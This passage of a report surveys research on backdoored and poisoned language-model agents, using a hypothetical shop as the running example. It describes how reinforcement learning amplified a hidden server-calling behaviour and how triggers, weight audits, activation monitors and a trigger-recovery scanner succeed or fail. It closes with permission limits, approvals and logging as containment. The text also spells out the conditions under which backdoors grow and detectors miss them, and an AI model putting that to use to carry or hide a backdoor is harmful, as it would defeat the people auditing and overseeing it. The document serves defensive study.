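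The biggest practical problem is that the shop can't check whether the method has worked, because it doesn't know what to test. It could get a rough idea by asking one employee to plant a secret backdoor in a copy of the model and another to clean it. The results also all come from one model and one benchmark. Every experiment added a second backdoor, so the results can't show how much ordinary finetuning at the same learning rate would have achieved.

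### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Lai and colleagues poisoned models to consult an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did so in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts, so a developer would probably have missed it. After training with clean tasks and an honest reward, the rate was 40 to 98 per cent on the training tasks and 13 to 30 per cent on unfamiliar questions.

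Attempts that used the server's correct answers scored better than the others. Qwen3-8B made 64 attempts per training step. If 0.2 per cent of attempts called the server, about one step in eight would contain a call, and each success would make the next call a little more likely. The measured rate stayed at zero for 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 512 attempts per step, which may help explain why its rate began to rise as early as step 40.

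In a version of the attack with a trigger, the trained Qwen3-8B called the server on about 30 per cent of test questions that contained the trigger and on none of the others. This version needed only 40 to 45 poisoned examples, compared with about 3,000 for the version without a trigger.

In one run, accuracy rose from 44 to 97 per cent, which would have pleased a developer. The share of attempts that used the server also rose, from 2 to 97 per cent, and Lai and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the server. The shop could catch this by testing its trained agent with the network switched off, because an agent that had only learned to rely on the server would do much worse.

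A poisoned model could also learn more harmful behaviour from the server than a brand preference. When the server added insecure code to its answers, the share of insecure code that Qwen3-8B wrote on new tasks rose from 6 to 72 per cent, counting only responses in which the model did not call the server. A model without the earlier poisoning stayed at 2 per cent under the same training.

The attack depends on several conditions:

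- The training environment must allow connections to outside servers.
- The malicious behaviour must earn more reward than the model's own attempts.
- The earlier poisoning must be strong enough. Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step run on a model poisoned at a lower rate, 2 per cent, and the behaviour never grew.
- The reinforcement-learning tasks must partly overlap with the poisoned data, and the server needs good answers to them. The experiments used public datasets, so the server could look the answers up.

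The first condition is the easiest for the shop to remove. Blocking outside connections during training might also help remove the behaviour, since a call that gets no answer wastes part of an attempt, which should tend to lower the attempt's score. The shop should still log the blocked calls, because a sudden increase would be good evidence of earlier poisoning. Isolation doesn't protect against a malicious tool inside the practice environment, though. A vendor that supplies a replica of some business software could make one of its tools return answers as the server did.

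### Why the results differ

| Later training | Attacker's trigger in the training data? | Did the malicious behaviour raise the reward? | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean finetuning, Boisvert and colleagues | No | No reward involved | Attack success stayed above 90% |
| Reinforcement learning, Boisvert and colleagues | No | No | Almost none |
| Reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues | Yes, or no trigger needed | Yes | Rose from near zero to 40 to 98% on training tasks |
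| Adding a known backdoor, Huang and colleagues | No | No reward involved | Erased in 56 of 100 experiments |

The rewards explain why Lai and colleagues saw the behaviour grow and Boisvert and colleagues saw no change, but they can't explain why the behaviour was erased in other cases, because the attacker's trigger was missing there as well.

A likely reason is that the defender's data closely resembled the attacker's. Both datasets put the trigger in the same parts of the prompt and followed it with a harmful tool call, so learning the new backdoor may have altered the weights behind the old one. The defender's training was also fairly strong. Huang and colleagues ran it at the attacker's learning rate, while the clean finetuning in the customer-service test used a tenth of that rate.

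The shop therefore can't assume that an extra round of training is neutral. It should test the agent after the final training stage, even if an earlier version passed, and check the agent's tool calls as well as its scores.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

An audit of the weights doesn't need the trigger, because whatever the poisoning taught the model is stored there all the time. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare a finetuned model with the version from before finetuning:

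ΔW = W_finetuned − W_original.

One method extracts the 20 strongest directions from two of the tables of changes in each layer of the model. These directions tend to correspond to what the model has newly learned. While the model handles ordinary requests, a monitor records how closely its internal activity lines up with each direction. The monitor then flags any request that produces activity outside the recorded range.

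On chat models with backdoors, this method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered responses in eight of nine set-ups, and less than 1 per cent of ordinary requests. In the ninth, it flagged 67 per cent of triggered responses, probably because the trigger words were common in the conversations used to set the range.

Boisvert and colleagues got very different results with agents. The monitor caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, so it did little better than flagging everything. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the calibration data, the examples that set the normal range. In customer service, most of these examples were general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal.

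There may also have been too little calibration data. Zhong and Raghunathan show that, after calibration on n ordinary requests, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions. The shop's model has 28 layers, which gives 1,120 directions. With 1,000 calibration examples, the number used in the customer-service test, the limit is above 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. With 10,000, as in the web test, it is about 22 per cent, so the mismatch in the data must have caused most of those false alarms. A limit of 1 per cent would require about 224,000 examples.

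If the shop handles 3,000 sessions a day, it could collect that many in about 75 days. Those sessions would match its real work far better than a public dataset would. But if the trigger appeared in any of them, the monitor would learn to treat it as normal.

The method also needs a clean earlier version of the model to compare against. If the shop finetunes a model that already has a backdoor and compares the result with that same model, the difference won't contain the backdoor. If the pretraining text was poisoned, a clean earlier version may not exist. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using only the finished weights, and their results ranged from perfect detection to little better than guessing.

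In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) turned the weight changes from finetuning into a one-page summary of the words they affected most. A language model acting as an auditor read the summary along with a description of what the finetuning was meant to do. The tests used a small code-writing model, with 270 million parameters, and a backdoor that redirected web requests to a different host. The auditor flagged 40 of 47 models with the backdoor and 7 of 320 without it. If one model in a hundred had such a backdoor, about three in ten flagged models would actually contain it, and a person could feasibly investigate those flagged.

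The auditor missed all 48 backdoors in adapters. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also found that OpenAI's Astra, given only the weights, did no better than chance at distinguishing backdoored adapters from harmless ones.

A simpler check did at least as well in Bulut's study. Bulut ran the original and finetuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that finetuning had made more likely. With that list, the same auditor found 46 of the 47 backdoors, and 41 of the 48 in adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so the backdoor must have shifted the probabilities slightly even when it didn't change the output. The shop could make a similar comparison of the probabilities its agent gives to different tool calls. However, Bulut didn't test the check on agents or against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

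The newest audits of agents look for Lazarus, an attack that edits a model's neurons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave two language models full access to 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 per cent of the edited models and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56 per cent. Both rarely flagged a clean model as edited, but Astra gave no verdict on 99 per cent of the clean ones, so it wouldn't help an organisation decide whether to use a model.

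An automatic detector based on five measurements of the weights found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. This accuracy may not carry over to other models, because all the edited models were variations on three originals and the detector had trained on other variations of the same three. The result is also weak evidence that the detector would catch a backdoor from poisoned traces, since finetuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas this kind of edit makes large changes to a few neurons.

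### Recovering the trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft tries to make a model reveal its own trigger. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different settings. Some of these repeat poisoned training examples.
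2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model pays little attention to the trigger while reading the rest of the question.
4. It checks whether the best candidates really change the model's behaviour.

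The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single fragment did so about half the time.

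Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, and an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, which would otherwise help the scanner.

Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger. This tested the idea behind the scanner's sampling step, not the complete scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports an attempt to work backwards from the harmful action to this kind of trigger, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

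The shop has reason to worry about such triggers, because a customer's location or a type of product will appear in its orders without the attacker's help. The scanner's tests also didn't cover triggers that appear partway through an agent's conversation. In a poisoned customer-service trace, the trigger may be in a tool's reply several turns in, and samples that start from the first message might never reach it. The final step would also need a new measure, such as the number of calls to unknown servers.

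Another option is to monitor the model for a switch to malicious behaviour instead of looking for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers of internal activity that distinguished normal from malicious states almost perfectly in controlled tests, but warns that they may fail on other models or against an attacker who trains the model to evade them. In a case study by Zhong and Raghunathan, similar classifiers could not cleanly separate prompts with a trigger from those without one.

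### Limiting the damage from a deployed agent

Since a backdoor may survive both later training and audits, the shop should limit what its agent can do if the backdoor is triggered. Zeng and colleagues point out that how much damage the agent could do depends on its permissions, not on the size of the change to its weights. They recommend keeping credentials and sensitive systems out of its reach, logging its actions and requiring approval for consequential ones. These measures don't remove the backdoor, but they work even if nobody knows the trigger.

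An agent handling one customer's return doesn't need access to every customer's address. The shop's software can open a single order at the start of a session and refuse requests for any other. A triggered leak then exposes one customer's data instead of the whole database. However, some honest requests, such as merging two accounts, will need an employee.

The harness's list of permitted servers for outbound connections would have stopped the leaks in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, but not a leak through an approved email tool. The shop can reduce that risk by letting the agent email only the address already on the customer's account, and by requiring a separate identity check before the agent can change that address.

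If the shop handles 600 refunds a day and a person takes a minute to confirm each one, approving them all would take ten hours of staff time, and tired employees would soon approve everything. Reviewing only the largest tenth would take an hour. An attacker could then keep each refund below the review threshold, so the shop also needs a daily limit on the total that the agent can refund without approval.

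The employee should see the customer's request, the exact action and its destination as well as the agent's explanation, because the explanation may leave out a malicious call.

These controls can also reveal a backdoor. When the harness blocks a call to an unknown server, the shop should save the whole session, take the agent out of service and replay the session with parts of the input removed until the call disappears. This may identify the trigger, which makes removal much easier. Huang and colleagues removed the backdoor every time they trained directly on its known trigger. But 8 of the 60 other backdoors they measured in the same models remained above 5 per cent, so the shop should also trace the poisoned data and retrain from an earlier, clean version.
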